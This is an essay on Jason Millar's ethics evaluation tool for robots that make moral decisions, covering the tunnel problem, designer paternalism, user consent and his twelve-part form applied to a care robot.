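# Jason Millar's ethics evaluation tool for robots that make moral decisions

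## Why Millar thinks some design choices belong to the user

Jason Millar's ethics evaluation tool is a twelve-part form for teams that design robots. It helps them find where a robot will make a moral decision for its user, and judge whether the designers should make that decision in advance. Millar is an engineer turned philosopher who has taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa. He published the form in 2016 in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, as the appendix to *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*. The paper also gives the moral argument behind the form and five requirements for any such tool.

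Millar's argument starts from the fact that engineers design a product away from what he calls the use context, the situation in which somebody lives with it. A setting that seems like ordinary caution to an engineer can seem very different to the person who has the machine at home. Millar illustrates this with four invented cases.

### The four cases

In what Millar calls the tunnel problem, Sarah is riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips and lies across the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Sarah. It goes straight on and kills the child. The tunnel problem has become much better known than the form.

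Steve owns Jibo, a small talking desktop robot that its makers market as a "family member". He bought it mainly as a wingman. Jibo chats to his dates, looks them up on social networks and adjusts its tactics to what has worked for other Jibos. One evening, while Steve is in the kitchen starting dinner, Jibo tells several very sensitive stories about him, without his knowledge, to the woman he is seeing, because such stories improve his chances.

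In Millar's example, Mia is a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone and has broken her pelvis and an arm falling down the stairs. Her healthcare team suggests renting C-bot, a care robot that cleans, fetches meals and drinks, and helps with medication, so that she can leave hospital far earlier. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon she drinks more than the robot's programmed safety profile allows, and C-bot tells her that it won't bring her any more alcohol.

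Jane has an implanted defibrillator, which shocks her heart when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. It has saved her twice in almost ten years. Now she is dying of pancreatic cancer and wants it switched off because she is afraid of being shocked at the moment of death. Patients compare the shock to a horse's kick in the chest. Her team has agreed not to attempt resuscitation, but the physician who oversees the device refuses to deactivate it, saying this would be a kind of assisted suicide.

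### Hard cases, and whether a machine has to settle them

Millar calls all four examples "hard cases", a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard case, each option is better in some respects and none is better all things considered. Sarah can weigh the horror of watching a child die against her own death and its effect on her family, but on Chang's account no further fact settles how the two compare overall. An engineer can look up the right answer to a braking-distance problem, but if the tunnel problem has no right answer, technical skill gives nobody a better claim to choose.

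In *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Roger Crisp doubts that the case has no right answer. He points out that Millar himself thinks it would be absurd to let a buyer choose a program that swerves only to avoid males. So some answers are wrong, and Millar has to explain why a person's moral convictions count within a certain range but not outside it. Crisp finds it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer and nobody knows what it is. That would still be a reason to let individuals choose within the range, but a weaker one than Millar's, because it would no longer hold once somebody gave a good argument for one option. Crisp goes on to offer such an argument.

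The next premise is that robots working without a human beside them will have to settle hard cases. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), the technology ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticize a similar claim. They distinguish between placing a machine in a morally charged situation and giving it a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on those calls, but the human operator makes the decision. Similarly, nobody thinks a coffee machine needs to reason about ethics because it is in a hospital. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want engineers to build safe robots and stop calling them moral, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

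Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a case very like Mia's, in which an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot fetches the wine, is it a good robot because it does as its user asks, or has the user misused it to make a poor choice about health? They think the difficulty of answering this is a reason not to give the robot a part in the decision.

Machine ethicists, who try to build ethical behaviour into computers, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). The contributors answer separately and disagree a good deal. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson accept the distinction and would keep a human in the loop where people do not agree about the ethics. The only thing they regard as inevitable is that people are building machines whose independent actions have moral significance. Ben Byford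 objects that in many settings there is no time to wait for a human. A car's occupant, for example, may not be alert and may have far too little time to respond. Fabio Fossa's reply is closest to Millar's thinking. He argues that if a job calls for moral agency when a person does it, giving that job to an autonomous machine also gives it the moral role, whether or not anyone intended that.

I don't think the critique refutes Millar, because his premise is more modest than the one it attacks. C-bot compares a number with a threshold rather than reasoning about ethics, and whoever set the threshold has already decided how much Mia may drink in her own house. The phrase "automating ethical decision-making" overstates this. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins do add a point that a design team could use, which is that when there is time to ask, a designer can often leave the moral role with a person,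 as Corti's designers did. C-bot could tell Mia how much she has had and then bring her what she asks for. When a car is a second away from a child, there is no time to ask anyone, so Sarah could only have had a say beforehand, through a setting.

### The device as somebody's proxy

A year earlier, in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) had explained why it matters who chose the threshold. He begins by rejecting the idea that artefacts are morally neutral and that only the people around them can be the subject of moral analysis. Instead, he compares devices to moral proxies in hospitals. A moral proxy is a person who makes a moral decision on someone else's behalf, such as a relative who decides about treatment for an unconscious patient, and Millar extends the term to devices. Courts in Canada and the United States expect the relative to choose what the patient would have chosen,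 so the ideal proxy passes on the patient's wishes without making any decision.

Real proxies find it hard to keep their own feelings and interests out of the decision. Millar cites a Canadian case in which the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old boy refused a routine operation to clear a blocked shunt that drained fluid from his brain, because they believed it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that they had not acted in his best interests. Millar suggests that a well-designed device might come closer to the ideal proxy than a relative does.

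Leaving a defibrillator switched on means it will attempt resuscitation, while switching it off respects a decision against that. The setting therefore reflects someone's answer to a moral question, and the device acts as a proxy for whoever set it. Millar treats the device *as if* it were a proxy, so he needs no theory of machine minds. He then applies the same analysis to the tunnel case, this time with Steve as the passenger. If Google's engineers program the car always to protect its occupant when the car is not legally at fault, it acts in the tunnel as Google's proxy, even though Steve might have felt obliged to risk his own life for a child.

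In medicine, deciding for another person what is best for them is called paternalism. Physicians practised it openly well into the twentieth century. They told patients what the best decision was, sometimes acted against their stated wishes, and commonly lied to them as a matter of principle. Medical ethics has since replaced paternalism with informed consent. To give it, a patient must be able to grasp what is at stake, understand a reasonably full set of options and their consequences, and choose without pressure. The patient may also change their mind at any time.

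A factory default that nobody explained to the buyer doesn't meet the condition of understanding, so Millar wants users to activate morally loaded modes explicitly. He also holds that leaving Steve out of the decision is paternalistic even if the car happens to do what Steve would have wanted, because the wrong lies in taking the choice from him. But the conditions can also count against leaving a choice to the user. Consent requires a capable person, and in one of Millar's own cases, it is not obvious that Mia, who is addicted and has had several drinks, is capable when she asks for another.

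Millar's last step is to compare designers with physicians. Physicians know a great deal about their patients' bodies and prospects, but they may not impose answers to hard cases on them. Millar therefore sees little reason to let designers impose answers on users they have never met. In *An ethical dilemma*, a 2014 column for the robotics news site Robohub, he argues that the technical ability to build a self-driving car does not give designers the authority to make moral decisions for everyone who rides in one.

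### Jane's physician

Jane's case fits the argument least well because clinical ethicists reject her physician's belief that switching off a defibrillator amounts to helping her kill herself. In Relias Media's *Experts*, an article urging hospitals to write policies on deactivation, a clinician named Mueller says the aim is to remove a treatment the patient finds burdensome, not to cause the patient's death. Daniel Sulmasy of the University of Chicago adds that clinicians may withdraw a defibrillator for the same reasons as any other life-sustaining treatment. He sees no moral difference in the device being inside the body, though that may make withdrawing it feel different.

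The American Medical Association took the physician's view in the mid-1970s. It accepted that a doctor might decline to put a patient on a ventilator, but not that a doctor might take the patient off it intending to let them die. By the standard Mueller and Sulmasy describe, Jane's physician is mistaken, and a hospital policy or a different physician would solve her problem without any change to the device.

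The designer still has to decide who can turn the device off. Millar considers the objection that patients might turn off a defibrillator by accident, in haste or while confused. He agrees that designers must guard against accidents, but he argues that guarding against the deliberate choice of a competent patient is different, and that putting a gatekeeper between Jane and her own device may be as hard to justify as putting one between her and a human proxy. I think he is right up to a point. Still, the paternalism in her story comes from a person who could have helped her and refused, which is a different fault from that of a designer who wrote the code years earlier and had never heard of her.

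### The child in the road

The comparison with medicine is weakest here because Jane's decision is about her own death, while Sarah's is also about the death of a child.

In his column, Millar calls the tunnel problem "effectively an end-of-life decision" for the driver. An old driver might always choose to die for a child, he writes, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall to spare even a deer. Crisp reports that Millar, in an article for *Wired*, suggested letting buyers pick their own "ethics package". One reader who commented on Crisp's post objected with another medical comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. The reader predicted that most car owners would protect themselves and their passengers at the expense of everyone outside, just as most patients in that position would keep the organ. Since a collision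 involves at least two parties, the commenter concluded that the decision has to be collective, which in practice means government regulation.

Millar writes that Steve should choose, rather than the manufacturer, because Steve's life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. But this gives no reason to put Steve ahead of the child, whose life is also at risk and who has no proxy in the car. Informed consent lets a patient refuse treatment for herself, but it does not let her consent on behalf of a stranger.

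Millar answered in the comments under the post. He said he had devised the tunnel problem to point out limits to engineers' moral authority, and denied that he was simply advocating that owners should override safety settings for their own benefit. He referred readers to the 2015 article for the fuller argument. His answer is fair, because the case does show that engineers have no special claim to make the decision, but it doesn't settle whether passengers or lawmakers should make it.

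Crisp proposes a rule that, other things equal, cars should kill their users before they kill innocent people in the road. People disagree about whether a driver may hit the child to save herself, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong for her to swerve and die instead, so a driver who wants to minimise the chance of acting wrongly should swerve. Crisp adds that if cars could not tell a child who has wandered into the road from someone who steps out on purpose to make them swerve, perhaps they should all carry straight on, so as not to encourage people to step out deliberately. Other commenters objected to applying the reasoning about drivers to cars. They said that it is admirable for a driver to give up her own life, but that this is different from a car taking it from her.

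Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who advises carmakers, has leaned towards bystanders for a different reason. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, he suggests that whoever introduces a new risk to society, such as a robot car, should perhaps bear most of that risk, which would favour a cyclist over the people in the vehicle. But Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?* quotes him as saying he would not want his own car to sacrifice him to save one or two others, though he thinks it plainly wrong for a car to put its owner first no matter how many people would die.

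Individual settings can also harm people collectively. Each passenger is safer in a car that protects its occupants, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses that setting, more people may die than under a shared rule that minimised deaths, and those who chose it will face such cars when they cross the street. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a reason for a mandatory setting, but Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues against both mandatory and personal settings, and treats cars with no ethics setting as a third possibility. Legislatures have not settled the question either. Germany led in regulating self-driving cars with an act of 2021, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of that act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

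All this weakens the tunnel problem more than Millar's general position. In Mia's case, as in Jane's, the serious risk falls mainly on the person who wants to decide, so the medical comparison holds up well. Jibo's case falls between these two and the tunnel problem. The secrets are Steve's, but the robot is also trying to influence the woman in his living room, and asking his permission would not protect her. Millar acknowledges in a note that a machine built to win her trust this way would be manipulating her.

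### What the poll found

Millar expects engineers to regard all four designs as acceptable, since society gives them wide authority over what they build. He thinks users would disagree, citing a survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies the design and governance of robots. According to Millar's 2016 paper, the initiative presented participants with the tunnel problem and asked whether engineers had the moral authority to decide how the car should respond, and 77% said no.

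The published results look different. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that respondents were asked who should determine the car's response, and 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. The 77% is the sum of the first two figures. We can reasonably infer that those people did not want engineers to decide, but none of them said "no" to a question about engineers' authority. Millar also describes the choice between users and policymakers as a near-even split, which understates the eleven-point gap.

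The sample is weak evidence in any case. About 113 readers of a robotics site chose to take part, 93 of them men and 20 women. The site had invited them through Millar's own column, which argued at length that designers should not make this decision, so anyone who read it before answering had heard one side of the argument. Millar was also one of the five people who wrote up the results.

Of the respondents, 64% wanted the car to go straight and 36% wanted it to swerve and kill them, which Millar rounds up to "nearly 40%". It is more awkward for Millar that 48% called the question easy, while 28% found it moderately difficult and 24% found it difficult. Those who would swerve were about as likely to find it easy (51%) as those who would not (47%). This does not refute Millar, because a hard case in Chang's sense need not feel hard, but it suggests that many people believe the tunnel problem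 has a right answer and disagree about what it is.

Millar warns against relying too much on such numbers. He writes that even if 99% of users preferred to sacrifice the child, designers would not be entitled to hard-code that decision into a car, because strong majority support for a robot's behaviour does not necessarily make it an appropriate design decision. The warning also applies to the 77%, since it is hard to see how a smaller majority could settle who should decide if 99% could not settle what the car should do. The poll is some evidence of what buyers may expect, but the moral argument cannot depend on it.

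### From argument to principle

Millar ends the 2015 article by admitting that a "practical gap" remains. An engineer fully persuaded by the article would still not know what to do differently at work. His doctoral thesis of the same year, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, moves from the proxy comparison to a practical tool, and in the 2016 paper he sets out to fill the gap with one.

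Before presenting the tool, Millar condenses his argument into a design principle, labelled (A). Designers who automate ethical decisions "must not create technology that subjects users to morally problematic paternalism". He concedes that this is of limited help in the design room. Applying the principle depends on deciding which paternalism is "problematic", because Millar does not think all paternalism is wrong. He has already said that asking users about every possible crash would put unreasonable barriers in the way of cars that could save lives.

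Millar's example of acceptably making decisions for someone else is a nurse in an intensive care unit. Once a patient has given informed consent to a course of treatment, the nurse can choose and administer drugs without asking permission for each one, as long as the choices meet the standard of care for that treatment. If the course of treatment changes, someone has to go back to the patient or the patient's proxy. The nurse's freedom depends on the patient's earlier agreement and on a professional standard that limits what the agreement covers. Someone who rents a care robot without hearing about its alcohol limit has given no such agreement, and robotics has no standard of care that a manufacturer could use to decide how many drinks are too many.

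## Five requirements for a usable tool, and who should apply it

Under Principle (A), a design team still has to work out which paternalism is acceptable. Millar sets out five requirements for a tool that could help, and he means them to apply to any ethics tool in robotics. The tool should match the depth of review to the possible harm, take the user's point of view, and accept that people treat robots as social partners. It should also help designers follow their profession's code of ethics and tell acceptable design features from unacceptable ones.

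### Matching the review to the harm

Millar wants a proportional approach. The more harm a feature could do, the more closely a team should examine it and the more the team should demand of the finished design. Harm includes injury, distress and loss of autonomy. Jane's defibrillator needs the closest examination, while a team can spend less time on features with less at stake. This approach should protect users without delaying useful robots.

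Millar's model is Canadian research ethics, where a board reviews studies involving people before they begin. He cites the 2010 edition of the national policy. The current edition, the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), has wording very close to his, including the aim of "reducing unnecessary impediments". A board normally delegates minimal-risk studies to one or more reviewers and considers riskier ones in full. The Government of Canada defines risk by how serious and how likely a harm is, and wants reviewers to judge seriousness from the participant's perspective as far as they can.

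Under the same policy, a study has minimal risk if its possible harms are no greater than those participants face in the related parts of their everyday lives. This would be awkward to apply to Mia, because she already drinks heavily and a robot that brings her drinks might seem to add little risk. But the policy also gives boards special obligations towards people who already live with a lot of risk, and a study must not make them more vulnerable.

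Millar also departs from his Canadian model by letting both the level of scrutiny and the design requirements vary with the harm. In Canada, a lighter review does not lower the ethical standard, because the same core principles apply to every study. Under Millar's approach, a team that underestimates a harm will examine the feature too lightly and also set design requirements that are too weak.

### Taking the user's point of view

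C-bot's alcohol limit is reasonable from the manufacturer's side. The robot can hand out something harmful, so it should do so safely, and a limit also reduces the risk of a lawsuit. Mia sees it differently because she chose the robot over a longer hospital stay so that she could live more or less normally. Millar considers that choice a hard case in itself. A team that never considers her side will record the limit as a safety feature and miss that it also restricts her autonomy.

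This differs from ordinary user-centred design, which is mostly about usability, such as where to put the controls and how easy an interface is to navigate. An excellent interface would not prevent C-bot from refusing Mia a drink.

Millar also widens the idea of a user to "moral users", meaning everyone whose moral situation a technology changes, whether or not they operate it. Jane's defibrillator affects her physician, who has his own legal and ethical duties, and the nurses and paramedics who may have to treat her. It also affects her partner, who helps her decide whether to have the device and whether to keep it on.

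The definition is broad enough to cover the child in the tunnel problem and the woman Jibo tries to charm, though Millar doesn't apply it to them. Doing so would partly correct his focus on the passenger, but it would not settle whose wishes should take priority. Millar says that a team must consider the physician's needs alongside Jane's, but he gives no rule for cases where the two conflict, as they do in his own example.

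Millar suggests three existing methods for finding out what moral users care about, which a team could combine. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek proposed one of them, mediation analysis. Verbeek explains in *Materializing Morality* (2006) that products change what people notice and what they are inclined to do, so designers should predict these effects, assess them morally and write the results into the product's specifications.

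Designers can make such predictions by imagining the product in use. Verbeek's example is Eternally Yours, a Dutch design collective that wanted people to keep their belongings for longer. It designed a couch with a hidden pattern in the velour that appears as the fabric wears, so that the couch becomes more interesting with age. A more systematic method is for designers to discuss the product's likely effects on behaviour with users, pressure groups and companies while it can still be changed. Neither method reliably predicts unintended effects. Revolving doors, for example, were designed to keep out draughts but also keep out people in wheelchairs.

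Verbeek also considers the objection that designers who deliberately steer behaviour are governing people without giving them a vote. He replies that products steer behaviour anyway, so ignoring the effect leaves designers in charge of it. He therefore prefers the meetings, which give other people a say. His reasoning is close to Millar's worry about engineers' authority, and it suggests that a team filling in a form by itself would not be enough.

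Value-sensitive design starts from human values such as privacy, trust or autonomy. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) describes three kinds of investigation that designers repeat as a project develops. In conceptual investigations they clarify the values at stake, in empirical ones they study the people and their circumstances, and in technical ones they examine the technology itself. Millar regards his argument as an example of the method because it starts from the value of autonomy and ends with principle (A) as a design requirement.

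Value sensitive design has its own version of moral users. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never interact with it. They also want designers to explain why they included or left out particular groups. Millar's requirement would be stronger with a similar rule, because without one a team could leave out the child in the road and not have to give a reason.

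The third method, user polling, comes from the Open Roboethics initiative. Millar drew more from the initiative's tunnel-problem survey than its results supported. Polls can show what buyers expect and draw attention to issues designers have not considered. Millar accepts that polls have no basis in ethical theory, so he would use them to support the other two methods.

### Judging a robot as if it were a person

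People readily attribute thoughts and feelings to robots, and even roboticists do so with machines they built. Designers often encourage this, because a robot that speaks, makes eye contact and explains its actions is easier to deal with. Millar thinks an ethics tool should accept this tendency. If Mia relates to C-bot as a carer, the team should judge the robot's conduct as it would judge a human carer's.

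Millar develops the idea from a code that Riek and Howard proposed for people who work in human-robot interaction (HRI), in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014). The code begins with a "prime directive" that people should have all the rights and protections with robots that they ordinarily have with one another, and that a robot should treat them at least as respectfully as a human would, "to the extent feasible".

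Millar likes the spirit of this but finds it ambiguous. First, it's unclear which human is the standard. Some people always hold the door open, while the average person sometimes lets it slam when in a hurry. Second, it's unclear what counts as "feasible". Nobody can build a robot that feels bad about hurting someone, so it would be ridiculous to blame a designer for failing to. But a manufacturer could also say that a wingman robot cannot "feasibly" tell the truth all the time, because the product depends on some deception. On that reading, almost any commercial aim could excuse a robot from behaving well.

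Millar's solution, which extends his approach to proxies, is for a team to evaluate the robot as if it were a moral actor. This helps a team reject commercial excuses, since a human friend who gave away Steve's secrets could hardly defend himself by saying that his employer's business required it. It helps less with choosing a standard, because the team still has to decide what kind of person the robot is standing in for and how well to expect that person to behave.

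Riek and Howard think some bonding with robots is inevitable, but they want designers to consider whether to encourage or discourage it. They describe patients who become attached to a therapy robot and may end up worse off than before when the project ends and the robot goes away. Mia is only renting C-bot, so her team would also face the question of whether to encourage a bond.

### Four principles from the HRI code

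Millar wants ethics tools to help designers follow the HRI code, partly because this would strengthen the code itself. For a tool about paternalism, he picks four of its fifteen principles:

- Designers must always respect people's emotional needs.
- A robot's programming should have "maximal, reasonable transparency".
- Hardware, software and data processing must all follow trustworthy design principles.
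- Designers should make informed consent possible as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow.

Jane and Mia suffer emotionally from a decision somebody else made. Mia and Steve did not know how their robots would behave, which is a failure of transparency. Millar adds that users may rightly stop trusting a robot that disregards their autonomy, and he thinks all four cases call for better consent. He disagrees with Riek and Howard on one detail. They list consent as a legal matter, but he considers it an ethical one with roots in Kant.

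The principle on consent has the same problem Millar found in the prime directive. If "feasible" can include business reasons, so can "reasonable design objectives". Riek and Howard attach that phrase to five of their principles, including those on privacy and off switches. A company that doesn't want to ask Mia about alcohol could say that asking would spoil the product.

Millar's choice of principles also favours autonomy. He leaves out the principle that designers must always respect human physical and psychological frailty, though it bears on an alcoholic with a broken pelvis. A team that read only his four principles would find little to support C-bot's limit. Consent also cannot achieve everything he wants it to. Riek and Howard expect it to become less useful as robots take on jobs such as selling, where a customer may have no other way to get a service. They conclude that designers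 must then take more responsibility for managing risk.

### Telling acceptable features from unacceptable ones

Millar divides ethical evaluation into two tasks. A team has to find the features that raise ethical issues, then decide which of them are acceptable as they stand. He thinks mediation analysis and value-sensitive design are good for the first task. A team could use them to show in detail how C-bot's dispensing logic affects Mia's autonomy. He doubts that the team could use them to judge how serious this effect is, or whether it would be enough to explain the limit to her, let her change it, or remove it.

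Millar has a point, though he overstates it a little. Friedman and colleagues admit that the right balance between competing values "is not obvious", and they offer a process for working on it. But value-sensitive design can produce specific requirements. Van Wynsberghe (2013) used a version of it to design the "wee-bot", a robot for collecting and testing urine samples from children with cancer. In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, she reports that it let her translate ethical values into technical requirements. The method lacks a threshold for deciding when a response is sufficient, but Millar doesn't provide one either. He calls a feature acceptable if it includes "appropriate responses" to the issues it raises, so somebody still has to judge what is appropriate.

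### Ethicists on the team, or designers with training

Van Wynsberghe is a trained ethicist, and she and Robbins think evaluations like hers need one. In 2013 they proposed the "ethicist as designer", a full member of the design team who identifies the relevant values and helps turn them into requirements. They say an engineer with a little training could not do this as well as someone who has studied ethics for years, just as nobody would expect an ethicist to learn engineering that quickly. They also doubt that an engineer could carry the skill from one project to the next. They cite Facebook as a warning, since Mark Zuckerberg's assumptions about privacy led to a backlash from users.

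The Wyss Institute's *A model of collaborative ethics to guide translational research* contains a similar view from the life sciences. In it, a researcher named Rijssenbeek says that ethicists need to be on project teams so they can contribute while the science is under way, and that occasional review by an outside philosopher isn't enough.

Millar agrees with much of this. He thinks it would be as unreasonable to solve hard ethical problems with a lay understanding of ethics as to solve control problems with a lay understanding of control. But ethicists are expensive and scarce, even in hospitals, so hospitals train doctors and nurses to handle particular kinds of case themselves and to recognise the ones that need an ethicist. Millar proposes the same capacity-building approach for robotics. Similarly, Riek and Howard want practitioners to take ownership of ethics, and they warn against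 treating it as expertise "wholly detachable" from engineering.

Millar first replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins that many issues will recur. Ethicists could write a standard procedure for designing the off switches on implants such as defibrillators, brain stimulators and insulin pumps, and for deciding who may use the switches. The procedure would mark where a switch affects end-of-life decisions and include stories like Jane's so that designers could see when to call an ethicist.

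This would work well for problems that ethicists have already studied, but it is hard to tell whether a new case is a standard one. An engineer could easily treat C-bot's alcohol limit as a matter of ordinary dosage safety, like its limits on painkillers, and follow the usual procedure. Unless an ethicist had already written a story like Mia's, nothing in the procedure would prompt the engineer to ask for help.

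Millar's second reply is that van Wynsberghe and Robbins set too high a standard. Engineers accept some minor technical failures, and he thinks they can accept minor ethical failures too, so that ethicists can concentrate on the worst ones. Designers will miss some unacceptable features, but so will ethicists. This is reasonable up to a point, but a small harm from a mass-produced robot is repeated in every home that has one. Someone also has to decide which harms are minor, and deadlines and legal worries give designers a reason to call most of them minor.

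Under the Government of Canada's policy, the research ethics board, rather than the researcher, decides through its chair how closely to review each study. Delegated reviewers normally come from the board and report back to it, and they cannot reject a study without the full board's endorsement. So the precedent supports lighter review for minor cases, but it does not support letting designers classify their own cases.

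A better precedent for Millar is a screening chart from Alberta Innovates (2025), a Canadian provincial research agency. The chart separates research, which goes to an ethics board, from projects that only evaluate or improve an existing service. If a project of the second kind carries minimal risk, its leader can apply written ethics guidelines without a board, and a second-opinion process is available for cases that need more. The leader still consults the board about which kind of project it is. A robot company could similarly have someone outside the design team check the features that designers had marked as common or minor.

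### Capacity-building in 2026

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) describes a training course close to what Millar had in mind. The three-hour course is for engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students. Participants learn to spot ethical issues in an AI system, connect each one to a standard requirement such as privacy or human oversight, choose measures to address it, and reason about conflicts between requirements. They work in small groups, using a checklist of questions and choosing at most eight measures from a list. In one exercise, a self-driving taxi collecting an elderly patient from a hospital blocks an ambulance, and the group works out which design choices led to this and what to change.

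Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge the danger of a "tick-box" approach, in which people believe that completing a checklist makes a system ethical. To avoid this, they deliberately leave the checklist incomplete and have participants argue about it. Participants also have to separate serious issues from less urgent ones, since no team can deal with everything equally well. Millar would leave this judgement to trained designers.

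There is little evidence yet that a course like this prepares them for it. The eleven pilot sessions had 432 participants, but only one session, with 15 people, was for working AI researchers and engineers. The trainers made informal observations and did not measure what anyone learned. Their observations support Millar's fifth requirement, because participants found it easier to raise ethical issues than to move from those issues to practical measures.

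They are less encouraging about leaving designers to decide what is minor. Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical problem and overlooked the rest. Many engineers started with robustness and safety, while lawyers started with privacy and discrimination. Prégent and Grinbaum therefore tell trainers to make sure that groups discuss a wide range of issues. A design team working through a form on its own would have no trainer, so someone else would have to do this, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins want an ethicist largely for this purpose.

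## The twelve-part form, worked through on a care robot

Millar's tool is a form that a design team completes in writing. Most parts have a few lines of instructions, but there are no scores and no pass mark, so it is only loosely a checklist. Two teams could complete it for the same robot and reach different verdicts. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, Millar accepts this because research ethics reviews also vary with local customs, and he says that using the form well takes training and practice. He offers his completed example as a guide to the method, not as a definitive judgment on care robots for alcoholics. He also suggests that manufacturers could use such forms in an audit to demonstrate good design to an overseeing body.

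### The parts in order

Part 1 gives the form's purpose, which is to find design features that affect users' autonomy, especially by subjecting them to problematic paternalism. Part 2 reprints the four principles from the HRI code. In part 3, the team names and describes the robot.

Part 4 is a short story about somebody using the robot. The team has to describe the type of user and mention any vulnerability, such as a disability or mental illness. Millar uses Mia's story here. In part 5 the team identifies the feature behind the problem. For C-bot this is the "regulated substance dispensing logic", which determines how much alcohol, tobacco and medicine a patient can have. Only the alcohol settings matter in Mia's story.

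In Part 6, Millar lists the designers' three reasons for restricting the user. The designers could be liable if a user came to harm, they worry about users harming themselves during recovery, and some of them think people shouldn't drink that much. Recording the last reason is useful because a team could otherwise pass off disapproval as a safety concern.

In part 7, the team records the restriction's good and bad effects on the user. Mia is frustrated and angry, and withdrawal may make her physically ill. She cannot live her normal home life, and C-bot decides for her how much she may drink. Millar lists one benefit, a lower risk that she will injure herself in another fall.

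Part 8 is for other stakeholders who may have reasons to restrict the user. The team should consult them if possible. Millar lists only Mia's healthcare team, who want her to heal but also to live her normal life, including her unhealthy drinking.

For part 9, the team imagines people doing the robot's job and describes how they would normally treat the user's autonomy. Millar considers a healthcare professional, such as a registered nurse, and a personal caregiver. A nurse respects patients' autonomy, and in a hospital will usually go along with a request for something like alcohol, within reason, if it doesn't cause more harm than benefit. A personal caregiver generally doesn't restrict the person at all and concentrates on supporting their emotional and physical needs.

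Part 10 contains four general design responses:

- (a) The user gets minimal information about how the feature behaves. Designers, experts or policymakers decide its behaviour.
- (b) The user gets detailed information. Designers, experts or policymakers still decide.
- (c) The user gets detailed information and sets the behaviour in consultation with experts.
- (d) The user gets detailed information and can set, control or override the behaviour independently of experts.

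Responses (a) and (b) differ only in what the user knows, and (c) is the first to give the user some control. Millar wants designers to discuss the whole range of responses with users and other stakeholders, and to revise the list as they learn what works. In part 11, designers note any technical obstacles to the four responses, and Millar finds none for C-bot. In part 12, designers describe every acceptable version of the feature and explain their reasons.

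### How Millar reaches his verdict

Millar concludes that (c) and (d) are both acceptable for C-bot. He begins with the harms, and thinks Mia's distress and the possibility of withdrawal are serious enough to make (c) the minimum.

Of the two human models, Millar prefers the caregiver's norms to the nurse's because Mia uses C-bot in her own home. Even a nurse who visited her there would only recommend drinking less, and Mia would decide for herself.

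Millar gives less weight to the remaining risk, another fall, because Mia could injure herself while drunk with or without a robot. C-bot is supposed to let her live normally, and she normally drinks heavily, so he thinks it reasonable to let her set the limit without consulting a nurse.

Finally, he adds a safeguard to protect the designers from liability. Normally, Mia could drink until she couldn't walk to the kitchen for more. C-bot could therefore set her a task equivalent to getting up and fetching a drink, and refuse to serve her if she failed.

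### Weak points in the reasoning

The outcome depends heavily on the choice of human model. The nurse's norms include weighing harm against benefit, which could justify a limit, while the caregiver's norms include nothing similar. C-bot does some of both jobs, since it cleans and fetches meals but also helps with medication and does physical and psychological assessments. The home care nurse who settles the matter in part 12 is not one of the two models in part 9. Millar also leaves out the bartender, although he calls the case "C-bot the Unwelcome Bartender". People expect a bartender to stop serving a drunk customer, so a team that started from that model might well have kept the limit.

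Millar's argument about falls uses the wrong comparison. Millar himself says that Mia would get her own drink if she were not injured. Without C-bot she would be in hospital, or at home and hardly able to reach a bottle, so the robot does add to the risk. Part 7 also leaves out other possible benefits of a limit. Someone with a broken pelvis may be taking strong painkillers, which can be dangerous with alcohol. Withdrawal is a real harm, but it supports (c) better than (d), because a clinician could help Mia avoid it.

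The most serious gap is about Mia's capacity to consent. Millar records in part 4 that she is an alcoholic, but in part 12 he treats how much she drinks as her autonomous choice without asking whether she is capable of making it. She may well be capable, at least when sober, but the team should have to say whether she is and explain why.

Considering capacity would also show a problem with response (d), which combines setting a limit with overriding it. Mia could set a limit in the morning, with or without a nurse's advice, and C-bot could keep to it until the next day. Millar might object that a patient can withdraw consent at any time, but setting a limit in advance is still a real design option. A team choosing among the four responses could easily miss it because none of them deals with when the user decides.

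The safeguard brings back some of the paternalism that Millar wanted to remove. C-bot would again refuse Mia a drink because of a rule someone else had written, this time to protect the manufacturer from legal claims. A heavy drinker might also pass the test while dangerously drunk. Mia can barely move, so the designers would need a substitute for walking to the kitchen, and Millar doesn't describe one. This technical problem comes up only after the team has finished part 11.

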